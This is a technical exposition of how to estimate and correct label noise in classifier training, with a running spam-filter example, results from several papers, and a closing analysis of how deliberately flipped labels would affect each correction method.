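An image and its two neighbours are also less likely to share a class when the features are poor. Zhu, Song and Liu found that they almost always did with features from a network trained on clean labels. With features learned from labels that were 40% wrong, they did for about 80% of CIFAR-10 images and 68% of CIFAR-100 images. In email, the assumption that labels flip independently can also fail. If one user files a whole spam campaign as legitimate, neighbouring labels agree more often than they would with random flips, and the estimated flip rate is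 too low.

Even so, the estimates were useful. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels wrong, forward correction reached 62.3% accuracy with the neighbour-based matrix and 42.6% with anchor points. Zhu, Song and Liu also paid crowd workers to relabel CIFAR-10, and with the workers' errors the accuracies were 90.6% and 86.8%, respectively. Each figure comes from the epoch that scored best on clean test labels, which a provider without such labels could not identify.

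### Estimation from a small trusted sample

Staff can estimate $T$ by rechecking some of the labels and counting the errors. If they find 200 spam messages in a random sample and 60 of them are labelled legitimate, the estimated flip rate is 30%, with a standard error of about three percentage points. This requires no anchor points, accurate network or separation between the classes, but each class needs its own rechecked examples, and a random sample may contain very few from a rare class.

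Gold loss correction works even if the trusted messages have no noisy labels. It trains a network on the noisy data, applies it to the trusted messages, and averages the predicted noisy probabilities over those of each true class. Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, write this as

$$\hat T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k:\,y_k = i} \hat p(\tilde Y = j \mid x_k),$$

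where $n_i$ is the number of trusted examples of class $i$.

Gold loss correction averages predictions over the trusted messages in each class instead of relying on a single message, as the anchor-point method does, so one bad prediction has little effect. But the formula treats every trusted message as an anchor point. In the mailbox with invoices, the average probability of a spam label is 0.671 over the real spam and 0.129 over the real legitimate mail, so gold loss correction would estimate flip rates of 32.9% and 12.9%. Both estimates are off by the same amount, so the cut-off stays at 0.4, as before. In other mailboxes the errors may differ and shift the cut-off.

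Kye and colleagues also bound the chance that the error exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $K$ trusted examples per class, the part of the bound that depends on the trusted sample is $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2K}$. For an error of 0.1, this part falls to 5% at 185 examples per class. Other parts depend on the sizes of the network and the noisy dataset.

The FasTEN method relabels examples during training, which changes the flip rates, so it estimates $T$ again at every step from a small trusted batch. One output layer predicts noisy labels and supplies the estimate, while another predicts clean labels using forward correction. Each step takes a single backward pass, whereas comparable methods take at least three.

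### Selecting a pure group and counting its labels

In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), de Juan and colleagues replace each anchor point with a group of messages that almost all belong to one class, and the predicted probabilities with counts. Their simpler algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the noisy data into two halves.
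2. For each class, train a classifier on the first half to distinguish messages with that label from all others, and use it to score the second half.
3. Sort the second half by score and consider the top 50 messages, the top 51, and so on, where 50 is a minimum that the user sets. Keep the group with the highest share of messages that carry the label.
4. Use the shares of all the labels in this group as the row for that class.

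If the provider's best group for spam has 500 messages, with 350 marked spam, 100 newsletter and 50 personal, the spam row of the transition matrix is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An overconfident classifier doesn't harm this estimate as long as it ranks the messages well.

### The error bound

For a group that the provider selects without using the labels it will count, de Juan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every entry in the row for class $j$ has an error of at most

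$$C_T\,(R_\gamma + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{m}} ,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $m$ the number of messages in the group.

For a given class, $R_\gamma$ is the smallest share of messages from other classes in any group that holds at least a fraction $\gamma$ of all mail. It is zero if anchor points for the class make up at least that fraction. If the class has no anchor points, $R_\gamma$ stays above zero however small $\gamma$ is, and leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

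The term $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ measures how much an imperfect classifier raises the share of other labels in the chosen group above the lowest share possible for a group of the required size.

The factor $C_T$ converts errors in the choice of group into errors in the row:

$$C_T = \frac{2}{T_{jj} - \max_{l\ne j} T_{lj}} .$$

The denominator is the gap between the diagonal entry and the next largest entry in its column. For spam this is $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$, so $C_T$ is 3.3. Replacing 1% of a pure spam group with newsletters lowers the share marked spam by 0.6 percentage points, because a tenth of newsletters are also marked spam. The smaller the gap, the harder it is to notice other classes in the group. With 45% pair flips, the gap is $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.1$ and $C_T$ rises to 20.

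The last term is the sampling error of the counts. For three classes and 95% confidence, it is 0.40 for a group of 50 messages and 0.13 for a group of 500. A larger group makes the counts more precise but usually includes more messages from other classes.

The bound is loose. If 5% of a spam group are newsletters, the expected row is 0.67, 0.23 and 0.10. Each entry is wrong by at most 0.03, whereas $C_T \times 0.05$ is 0.17. Choosing the cut-off from the same messages that supply the counts weakens the guarantee much further, because it replaces the last term with one so large that the provider's bound exceeds 1 even if the group contains all 5,000 messages in the second half.

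De Juan and colleagues avoid most of this loss with a second algorithm. It trains a classifier to accept or reject messages under each of about 20 penalties for rejection, and keeps the penalty that gives the purest group. Since it compares only 20 groups, the last term for 500 messages is 0.17. The classifier also doesn't have to rank all the messages correctly. Training took up to 43 times as long as with the simpler algorithm.

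They prove a matching bound for the anchor-point method. The terms in brackets have the same form, but the network's prediction error at one message replaces the sampling error. The prediction error shrinks very slowly when there are many features.

### The experiments

De Juan and colleagues flipped labels in four datasets and measured the average absolute error over all entries of $T$. Letter contains 26 printed letters described by 16 features, and Satellite contains six types of land. The table shows a selection of their results:

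| Noise | Data and classifier | Anchor points | Ranking | Accept or reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 20% symmetric | Letter, random forest | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 20% symmetric | Satellite, logistic regression | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.085 |
| 45% flips to one class | CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| 45% flips to one class | MNIST, neural network | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
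| 45% flips to one class | MNIST, logistic regression | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| 45% flips to one class | Satellite, random forest | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

The new algorithms did far better on Letter and usually better on the other datasets. Errors were mostly larger with 45% flips, as expected from $C_T$, and the anchor-point method did better in some of those comparisons. The accept-or-reject algorithm did best with strong classifiers.

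Another test used 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and increased the number of features from 100 to 1,000. The error of the anchor-point method grew, while the errors of the new algorithms barely changed. With more training data, the anchor-point method levelled off, but the new algorithms kept improving at about the same rate as an idealised method that starts from the true matrix.

These experiments measure errors in the matrix, not the accuracy of a classifier trained with it. They also leave out T-revision, Dual T, volume minimisation and the neighbour method. De Juan and colleagues add that their approach scales poorly to many classes, since each class needs its own classifiers, and that it may work poorly for rare classes.

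Their method includes a diagnostic plot of the share of messages with the class's label against group size. The curve usually fluctuates for small groups, levels off near $T_{jj}$, and then drops as other classes enter. They recommend the largest group on the level stretch. A curve that never levels off suggests that the classifier ranks poorly or that the class has no pure region.

### Choosing a method

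| Method | Needs anchor points? | Needs clean data? | Needs accurate noisy probabilities? | Sign that its assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | Yes | No | Yes, at single messages | Held-out messages with a predicted 95% chance of a label carry it much less often |
| T-revision | Near-anchor points, to start | No | Yes, to start | Negative entries, or different matrices from different starting networks |
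| Dual T | Yes | No | No | Few messages in a predicted class, or predictions that already match held-out label frequencies |
| Volume minimisation | No, but the classes must be well scattered | No | Learns them during training | The matrix changes with the weight on the volume term |
| Neighbour agreement | No | No | No, but needs good features | With three or more classes, the fitted matrix does not reproduce the counts of label triples |
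| Counting in a trusted sample | No | Yes, with both labels | No | The labels in the sample have different shares from those in the full collection |
| Gold loss correction | No, but the classes must barely overlap | Yes | Yes, on average | Its rows differ from direct counts on rechecked training messages |
| Pure groups | Regions that are nearly pure | No | No, but needs a good ranking | The share of the label never levels off |

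If staff can recheck a few hundred messages of each class, counting is the safest choice. Otherwise, pure groups suit classes that are easy to separate, and neighbour agreement suits data that already has good features. Volume minimisation is the best candidate when no message clearly belongs to a single class. Running two methods with different assumptions is an easy check, because a large disagreement means that at least one assumption is wrong.

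Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, because several methods can mistake the same ambiguity for noise. In the mailbox with invoices, the lottery messages produce the same level stretch and the same disagreements between neighbours whether the labels are noisy or error-free. Rechecking 20 of these messages would distinguish the two cases, because all 20 would be spam if the labels are noisy, whereas about six should be legitimate if they are error-free.

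## When flip rates depend on the input

The estimators in the last two sections rely on a crude lottery scam and a well-forged invoice having the same chance of a wrong label. If the chance varies with the content $x$, the flip rates become functions, and the noisy posterior is

$$\tilde p(x) = (1-\rho_+(x))\,p(x) + \rho_-(x)\,(1-p(x)).$$

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies this model under the condition that $\rho_+(x)+\rho_-(x)<1$ for every input, so that each label holds some information about its message. The provider can estimate the left side of the formula from the noisy labels, but the right side has three unknowns for every kind of message.

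### Why one label per message is not enough

In the mailbox of lottery messages, invoices and replies, 46% of the invoices carry the label spam. Many combinations of true spam share and flip rates produce this figure:

| Invoices that really are spam | Spam marked legitimate | Legitimate marked spam | Marked spam | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% | Block |
| 46% | 0% | 0% | 46% | Let through |
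| 90% | 53% | 37% | 46% | Block |
| 20% | 46% | 44% | 46% | Let through |

Under class-conditional noise, the flip rates estimated from anchor points, such as the lottery messages and replies, also apply to the invoices. Without that assumption, the invoices may have different flip rates, which can't be estimated from these anchor points.

Flip rates are even harder to determine when there are more classes. With ten classes, the labels on one kind of input supply nine independent frequencies, but its transition matrix has 90 free entries. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, give the extreme case, a matrix whose rows all equal the noisy posterior. It turns any clean posterior into the observed one, because the label no longer depends on the true class. The condition on the sum of the rates excludes this matrix but allows others arbitrarily close to it.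 In the last two rows of the table, the rates add up to 0.9.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) derives a limit on every learner from this ambiguity. It uses three inputs, one always positive, one always negative and one ambiguous, and constructs two scenarios that differ only in the ambiguous input. Suppose the ambiguous input is the invoices and the two flip rates add up to at most 0.4. In one scenario, 62.5% of the invoices are spam, and a fifth of that spam is labelled legitimate. In the other, 37.5% are spam, and a fifth of the legitimate invoices are labelled spam. In both scenarios, half of the invoices are labelled spam.

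Any method that uses only the noisy data behaves the same way in both worlds, so in one of them it makes the wrong choice and misclassifies 62.5% of the invoices instead of 37.5%. Im and Grigas use this construction to prove that every learner has a worst-case excess error of at least $\rho/16$, whatever the sample size, where $\rho$ is the upper limit on the sum of the two flip rates. For $\rho = 0.4$, this is 2.5 percentage points. Anchor points cannot remove this excess error, since the data already contain them for both classes.

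The only way out is to assume something about how the rates vary, or to obtain some clean labels.

### Equal rates for both classes

Suppose the flip rate $f(x)$ varies from message to message but is the same for both classes, for instance because some messages are hard to read. Then

$$\tilde p(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2f(x))\left(p(x) - \tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $f(x)$ is below one half, both sides have the same sign, so the most likely noisy label is also the most likely true class. Menon and colleagues prove that, under this condition, any method that converges to the best classifier on the noisy labels also converges to the best one on clean labels. The provider does not need to know $f$.

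This result covers only the cut-off of 0.5. Blocking a legitimate message usually does more harm than letting spam through, so a provider may want to block only when $p(x)$ exceeds 0.9. The matching cut-off on the noisy posterior is $0.9 - 0.8\,f(x)$, which is 0.86 for messages with a flip rate of 5% and 0.58 for those with a flip rate of 40%. A message with a 59% chance of being labelled spam therefore has a 60% chance of being spam if its flip rate is 5%, but a 95% chance if its flip rate is 40%.

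The result also assumes a flexible classifier. For a restricted family, Menon and colleagues cite a weaker guarantee by Ghosh and colleagues. If training minimises the number of errors on the noisy labels, the chosen classifier's error on clean labels is at most $1/(1-2\max f)$ times that of the best classifier in the family, where $\max f$ is the highest flip rate. If the best classifier has a clean error of 5%, the limit is 8.3% when no flip rate exceeds 20%, and 25% when none exceeds 40%.

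Staff can test the assumption separately for each kind of message. If they recheck 200 invoices and find 120 spam and 80 legitimate, they can estimate the difference between the two flip rates with a standard error of about five points. This error is small enough to detect the 20-point gap in the running example.

### Noise that preserves the ranking

People make more mistakes on hard cases. Menon and colleagues model this with two conditions. First, each flip rate is highest for inputs whose clean posterior is near one half and does not rise towards either extreme. Second, the difference $\rho_+(x)-\rho_-(x)$ does not increase as inputs become more likely to be positive. They prove that under these conditions the noisy posterior ranks inputs in the same order as the clean one. Class-conditional noise is a special case of this model.

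Under this model, a filter trained on the noisy labels ranks messages correctly, so the provider only needs to find the cut-off. Staff can recheck messages at different scores until they find the score at which half are spam. These checks also test the model's assumption, since the share of real spam should rise steadily with the score.

The order can easily reverse. If users delete obvious scams without reporting them, 60% of the lottery messages might be labelled legitimate and only 40% spam. With 46% of the invoices labelled spam, the filter would rank the invoices as more suspicious than the lottery messages.

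Menon and colleagues also tested the Isotron, a training method suited to this noise that alternates between fitting a linear score and fitting a rising curve that converts the score into a probability. The task was to separate handwritten sixes from sevens, with labels flipped more often near the boundary. With 16% of labels flipped, the Isotron and a regularised least-squares classifier both reached about 99% accuracy. With 45% flipped, the Isotron reached 80.9% and least squares 68.7%. They had removed the images closest to the boundary to make the classes perfectly separable, so the test gives little evidence about performance when classes overlap.

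### Limits on the rates and confidence scores

Upper limits on the flip rates can be enough to classify the easy messages, even if the exact rates are unknown. Suppose the provider knows that at most 30% of spam and 10% of legitimate messages of any kind are mislabelled. A message that is more likely legitimate than spam then has a noisy posterior of at most 0.55, and one that is more likely spam has at least 0.35. Lottery messages, at 0.7, are therefore classified as spam, and replies, at 0.1, as legitimate. Only the 1,000 invoices remain undecided, because their noisy posterior of 0.46 is between the two thresholds.

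A 2020 method by Cheng and colleagues uses limits of this kind. As Im and Grigas describe it, the method learns from examples whose labels agree with the best classifier and from others that experts have cleaned. An audit can show that a limit is wrong but can't fully confirm it, because the flip rate for a rare kind of message may exceed the limit unnoticed.

Confidence scores supply the missing information directly. Berthon and colleagues proposed in 2021 to learn from data in which each label comes with such a score. Suppose the score is the probability that the label is right. An accurate score would be 0.913 for invoices marked spam and 0.667 for those marked legitimate. The clean posterior follows without any flip rates:

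$$0.46 \times 0.913 + 0.54 \times (1-0.667) = 0.60 .$$

The scores have to be accurate, and staff can test this by rechecking labels with similar scores. Of 100 labels with a score of 0.9, 90 should be right, give or take three. Labellers who are confident in their mistakes would fail this test.

### Parts and shared error modes

Another approach uses a few shared matrices instead of one per input. Xia and colleagues (2020) treat an input as a combination of parts and attribute the labelling errors to the parts. In email, these might be a forged sender address, a link or an attached invoice. A part that occurs in thousands of messages provides far more evidence about labelling errors than any single message.

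Ren (2026), in *MIND*, applies a similar idea to labels that another model has produced. Such errors cluster. A model that labels points in 3D scans of rooms tends to fail on edges and thin objects, whichever class they belong to. Ren assumes $K$ error modes, each with its own matrix $T^{(k)}$, and gives every input a mixture of them:

$$T(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k(x)\,T^{(k)},$$

where the weights $\omega_k(x)$ add up to 1. With 13 classes and 16 modes, this leaves 2,496 free rates for the whole dataset, instead of 156 for every point. Training works as follows:

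1. Divide the network's features into 16 equal blocks, and add a penalty that pushes the blocks to represent different things.
2. Set the weight of each mode according to how strongly its block responds to the input.
3. For each mode, count how often the network predicts class $i$ where the label is $j$, and update $T^{(k)}$ with a moving average of these counts.
4. Apply forward correction with the mixed matrix $T(x)$.

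On CIFAR-100 with 40% input-dependent noise, the method reached 46.2% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for forward correction with a single matrix and 31.6% without correction. It also cut the error in the estimated matrices from 0.42 to 0.18. On 3D scans with about 40% wrong labels, it scored 40.6% on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 34.1% for a single matrix, 33.2% without correction and 39.4% for the best rival. The lead over the rival is uncertain because Ren's appendix gives 38.4% for what appears to be the same configuration.

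Ren's theorem that the data determine the matrices has a gap. It assumes that each mode has a region of inputs belonging to it alone, where each class most often keeps its own label. Within such a region the noise is class-conditional, so flip rates of 30% and 10% can fit the same labels as flip rates of zero, as in the two accounts of the mailbox. Both sets of rates can meet the theorem's condition. The method therefore needs anchor points within each mode, or some substitute for them.

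Step 3 has a related weakness because it treats the network's predictions as the truth. If the network has learned to repeat the noisy labels, the estimated matrices would show no label noise. A provider can test each $T^{(k)}$ by rechecking the labels of a few dozen messages that belong mostly to mode $k$ and comparing the error counts with the matrix.

### Flip rates from an audit sample

With some rechecked labels, the provider can estimate the rates as functions of the content. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, do this with a small audit sample and estimate the noisy posterior from the large noisy collection. A message is more likely spam than not exactly when

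$$\tilde p(x) > \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\left(\rho_+(x)-\rho_-(x)\right),$$

which gives the cut-off of 0.4 in the running example. They relabel only the messages that lie further from this cut-off than a safety margin. Experts label the rest, or the training program draws random labels for them in each epoch according to their estimated spam probability.

The method helps when flip rates vary more smoothly with content than the classes do, because each audited message then helps estimate the flip rates of many others. It has no advantage for a single kind of message. For example, if 120 of 200 rechecked invoices are spam, the direct estimate of 60% is about three standard errors above one half, but the same audit places the invoices' noisy posterior only about two standard errors above its cut-off.

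### Relative signal strength

Without clean labels or a credible assumption, the provider can still train on the noisy labels as they are. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues measure how well this works with a quantity they call relative signal strength. For two classes it is

$$M(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde p(x)-\tfrac12}{p(x)-\tfrac12},\ 0\right\}.$$

For the lottery messages in the running example, this is $(0.7-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.4$. The table gives the values for the whole mailbox, and for comparison those with equal flip rates of 20%:

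| Kind | Share of mail | Clean posterior | Noisy posterior | Signal, rates of 30% and 10% | Signal, both rates 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 44% | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Invoices | 10% | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Replies | 46% | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Signal strength is the rate at which extra real mistakes show up as extra disagreements with the noisy labels. A filter that lets 100 lottery messages through makes 100 more real mistakes than one that blocks them, but only 40 more disagreements with the noisy labels, since 70 of the messages are labelled spam and 30 legitimate. For the invoices, signal strength is zero because the most likely label is legitimate but the most likely true class is spam.

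With more than two classes, the measure divides the gap between the leading class and each other class in the noisy posterior by the same gap in the clean posterior, and takes the smallest ratio. In the three-class example, a message that is certainly spam receives the three labels with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The noisy gaps are 0.5 and 0.6, and both clean gaps are 1, so the signal is 0.5.

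### A limit for every learner, and how close noise-ignorant training comes

Choose a signal level $\kappa$ and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of inputs whose signal may be no higher than $\kappa$. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that for any learner trained only on $n$ noisy examples, some problem of this kind leads to an expected excess error of at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \frac{c}{\kappa\sqrt n},$$

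where $K$ is the number of classes and $c$ a constant.

The first term comes from a problem in which a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is a single input that is always labelled class 1, while its true class may be any of the $K$. The labels then give no information about the true class, so a learner can only guess and is wrong on that input with probability $(K-1)/K$. The second term is the usual error from a finite sample, multiplied by $1/\kappa$. At equal flip rates of 20%, $\kappa$ can be almost 0.6, and a learner then needs about 2.8 times as much data to keep this term as small as with clean labels, as in the earlier sections.

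Noise-ignorant training nearly reaches this limit. If it picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements with the noisy labels, its expected excess error is at most

$$\varepsilon + \tilde O\!\left(\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac Vn}\right),$$

where $V$ measures the richness of the family of classifiers and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The proof splits the inputs in two. Where the signal is weak, the learner loses at most one mistake per input, which adds up to $\varepsilon$. Elsewhere its real excess error is at most $1/\kappa$ times its excess error on the noisy labels, which shrinks as the sample grows. The theorem assumes that the family contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. It also assumes that training really minimises the count of disagreements, which Angluin and Laird showed to be intractable in general.

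For the mailbox, setting $\kappa$ just below 0.4 makes $\varepsilon$ 10%, the share of mail that is invoices. With unlimited data, noise-ignorant training is guaranteed to come within ten percentage points of the best filter. It actually comes within two, because it makes 600 mistakes on the 1,000 invoices and the best filter makes 400. The lower limit of five points applies to the hardest problem with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$, and this mailbox is easier.

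In both bounds, $\varepsilon$ counts two groups of inputs, those whose most likely noisy label differs from their most likely true class and those with a weak but positive signal. If $\kappa$ were 0.5, $\varepsilon$ would also count the lottery messages and rise to 54%, even though the filter would eventually learn to block them with enough data.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues therefore prove a refined version for problems in which the share of inputs with a positive signal below $\kappa$ shrinks in proportion to $\kappa^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$. The constant term is then exactly the share of inputs whose most likely noisy label is wrong, and a poisoner would try to enlarge this share. The rest of the bound shrinks as $n^{-\alpha/(2+2\alpha)}$, so when $\alpha = 1$, halving it takes 16 times as much data.

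Im and Grigas had already reached a similar conclusion with a coarser measure. Their upper limit on the excess error of noise-ignorant training is $3\rho$ plus a sampling term, and their lower limit is $\rho/16$. Both grow in proportion to $\rho$, but $3\rho$ is 48 times as large as $\rho/16$. For the mailbox with equal flip rates of 20%, $\rho$ is 0.4, so the upper limit is at least 120% and guarantees nothing. The analysis based on signal strength shows that noise-ignorant training finds the best filter in this case, given enough data.

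Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that if the classes do not overlap, label noise leaves the best classifier unchanged exactly when, at every input, each true class keeps its own label more often than it receives any other. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, this can hold even when almost 90% of the labels are wrong. If the classes may overlap in any way, the best classifier is guaranteed to stay the same only if the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, although the error rate may still vary with the input.

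### A linear classifier on human label errors

These theorems cover a learner that does not memorise the noisy labels. A large network trained directly on those labels memorises them, so Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues take features from a network trained without them. They then fit a linear classifier on those features, treating the noisy labels as correct.

They tested this on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR image sets in which crowd workers supplied the labels. For CIFAR-10 the "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever any of three workers gave one, which makes 40% of the labels wrong. The features came from DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in percent, next to two methods from the public leaderboard of May 2024:

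| Noisy labels | DivideMix | ProMix | Linear classifier on DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, combined vote of the workers | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 95.2 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 92.6 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 | 73.8 | 83.2 |

The linear classifier had the best result on five of the six label sets, and ProMix beat it on the worst labels. The only settings to choose were the classifier's, and these were selected automatically by cross-validation on the noisy labels.

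Much of the advantage comes from the features. DINOv2 was trained on far more images than the rival methods used, and Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues find that the features determine the level of accuracy. Their experiments with three feature extractors support the narrower point that accuracy with extracted features barely falls as noise increases, whereas a network trained end to end on the noisy labels gets steadily worse. Feng and colleagues' frozen network held up under extreme noise for the same reason.

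They also estimated the signal strength by training one linear classifier on clean labels and another on noisy ones. On the worst labels, they conjecture that the most likely noisy label is wrong for at most 4% of images, even though 40% of individual labels are wrong. Human mistakes on this dataset seem to be frequent but rarely the most likely label for a given kind of image. A provider needs clean labels to make this estimate for email.

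### Benchmarks with controlled input-dependent noise

Results on human labelling errors come from a few datasets whose noise researchers cannot adjust. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, generate noise with a known cause. They degrade each input, for example with blur, fog or low contrast, have four or five different models label the degraded version, and use the label from one randomly chosen model for training. The 90 resulting settings cover small photographs, handwritten digits and census records, with 6% to 75% of the labels wrong.

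The pool supplies several labels per input, which makes it possible to measure how far the noise departs from the class-conditional model. Islam and colleagues calculate the average squared distance between each input's label distribution and the mean distribution of its class. This distance is zero under class-conditional noise, and it was positive in all 45 settings for photographs. A provider with only one label per message cannot calculate it.

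They compared three training methods on CIFAR-10, using an older benchmark in which imperfect models label undamaged images as a reference. Co-Teaching and DivideMix both treat examples with a high training loss as probably mislabelled. All methods trained on clean images with the noisy labels, and the table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Source of the wrong labels | Wrong labels | Noise-ignorant training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
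|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect models, undamaged images | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5 | 27.1 | 37.0 |

At nearly the same noise rate, the two special methods lost 12 to 23 points when the errors came from low contrast or Gaussian noise, while noise-ignorant training lost three or four. Gaussian noise increased the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label were frogs. A network learns such consistent errors easily, so their training loss is low and the special methods keep them.

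The result favours noise-ignorant training over methods that select examples by their loss. It does not show how noise-ignorant training compares with loss correction, because Islam and colleagues did not test forward correction or any method that estimates $T(x)$.

### When ignoring the noise is good enough

With enough data and a learner that does not memorise, ignoring the noise works as well as correcting it if the two flip rates equal each other at every input and the cut-off is 0.5. The same holds if the classes barely overlap and each class most often keeps its own label at every input. If the provider knows nothing about how the rates vary, ignoring the noise is close to the best possible approach in the worst case.

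Class-conditional noise with unequal rates is the main exception. When 30% of spam labels and 10% of legitimate labels are flipped, noise-ignorant training always misclassifies messages with a clean spam probability between one half and two thirds. These are exactly the messages with zero signal. In the mailbox, correction prevents 200 mistakes on the invoices, and peer loss can prevent the same number without needing the rates.

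This does not contradict the lower bound, which covers learners that must handle every possible pattern of flip rates. Assuming class-conditional noise rules out most of those patterns, because the rates estimated on lottery messages and replies must also apply to the invoices.

The same correction does harm if the assumption is false. Suppose people mislabel 30% of the lottery messages and 10% of the replies but read invoices carefully and label them all correctly. The noisy data are the same as before, but now only 46% of the invoices are actually spam. Correction blocks all the invoices and makes 540 mistakes, whereas training that ignores the noise lets them through and makes 460.

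If these are the only two possibilities, correction prevents 200 mistakes under the class-conditional account and adds 80 under the other. The provider should correct if it believes the class-conditional account has more than about a 29% chance of being true. Rechecking 200 invoices would help show which account is true, because the two accounts predict 120 and 92 spam messages among them, a difference of about four standard errors.

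## What a poisoner can do to each step

The methods described so far treat wrong labels as accidents. Suppose instead that a poisoner chose all 2,000 wrong labels in the provider's collection, for example by voting from hijacked accounts. The poisoner can change labels but not messages. Depending on which 2,000 labels the poisoner flips, the provider may lose only some data, or the filter may misclassify thousands of messages.

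To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that content determines the class of every message except the invoices, and that the filter makes the same prediction for all messages of the same kind.

### Random flips cost only data

If the poisoner flips the labels of 1,500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones chosen at random, the result is ordinary class-conditional noise. The proofs for loss correction depend on how the flips are distributed, so they still apply when the flips are deliberate. The estimators return flip rates of 30% and 10%, and with enough data the corrected filter matches one trained on clean labels.

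Under the guarantee that Natarajan and colleagues prove, the provider needs about 2.8 times as many messages as with clean labels, so 10,000 noisy messages are equivalent to about 3,600 clean ones. When half the mail is spam, the two flip rates add up to the number of flips divided by 5,000, however the poisoner splits them between the classes. With 4,000 random flips the collection is equivalent to 400 clean messages, with 4,500 to 100, and with 5,000 to none.

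Random flips do more damage when one class is rare. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 messages were spam, flipping 900 spam labels would raise $\rho_+$ to 0.9 and make the collection only as useful as 100 clean messages. Random flips also do more damage when added to accidental noise. If the labels already have flip rates of 30% and 10% and the poisoner changes a random 20% of them, the combined transition matrix is the product of the two matrices. Its determinant is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so the provider needs 7.7 times as much data as with clean labels.

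Against random flips, the provider doesn't even need the flip rates, because it can minimise the average of the error rates on the two classes. Blanchard and colleagues cite a proof by Menon and others that this average is the only measure based on those two rates that always has the same best classifier on noisy labels as on clean ones, whatever the flip rates and class shares.

### Concentrated flips with the same totals

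Now suppose the poisoner marks all 1,500 fake delivery notices in one spam campaign as legitimate and 500 genuine bank statements as spam. The other 8,000 labels are correct. Staff who recheck a random sample will still find flip rates of about 30% and 10%, so the provider uses the right overall transition matrix.

The filter still gets all 2,000 messages wrong. The delivery notices have a noisy posterior of 0, below the corrected cut-off of 0.4, and the bank statements have a noisy posterior of 1, above it. Forward correction fails too, because its loss on a message marked legitimate is lowest at a spam probability of 0. Peer loss, where lower is better, is lower for the poisoned filter ($0 - 0.48 = -0.48$) than for a perfect one ($0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$).

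The matrix records how many labels in each class were flipped, but not which ones. The poisoner has created messages whose most likely noisy label is wrong, and under the signal-strength bounds no learner can reliably recover the correct labels for those messages from the noisy labels alone.

The poisoner needs to flip only some of a campaign's labels. With a cut-off of 0.4, the filter lets a spam campaign through when more than 60% of its labels are wrong, and blocks a kind of legitimate mail when more than 40% are. The 1,500 flips can therefore hide a campaign of 2,499 messages, and the 500 flips can block 1,249 legitimate messages, for a total of 3,748 mistakes. Without correction, both thresholds are 50% and the same flips cause 3,998 mistakes. Correction reduces the number of mistakes by only 6%, and it makes legitimate mail easier to block.

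### The bias of the corrected loss

Backward correction is unbiased only if the assumed flip rates hold for the message in question. Let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the rates the provider assumes, and let $\rho_+(x)$ be the true flip rate of spam with content $x$. The average corrected loss of such a message is

$$(1-\rho_+(x))\,c_+ + \rho_+(x)\,c_- .$$

If $\rho_+(x)$ equals $r_+$, this average is the clean loss $\ell_+$, by construction. For any other rate it changes in proportion to the difference:

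$$(1-\rho_+(x))\,c_+ + \rho_+(x)\,c_- = \ell_+ + (\rho_+(x)-r_+)\,(c_- - c_+).$$

The gap between the corrected losses is the gap between the ordinary losses divided by $1-r_+-r_-$, so

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\rho_+(x)-r_+}{1-r_+-r_-}\,(\ell_- - \ell_+).$$

For a legitimate message, the plus and minus signs swap. Liu uses each input's own flip rates in the corrected loss and shows that this version is unbiased. This matches the formula, in which the bias is zero when $r_+ = \rho_+(x)$. With many classes, the same steps give a bias of $(T(x)-T)\,T^{-1}\ell$, where $T$ is the assumed matrix and $T(x)$ is the true matrix for that input.

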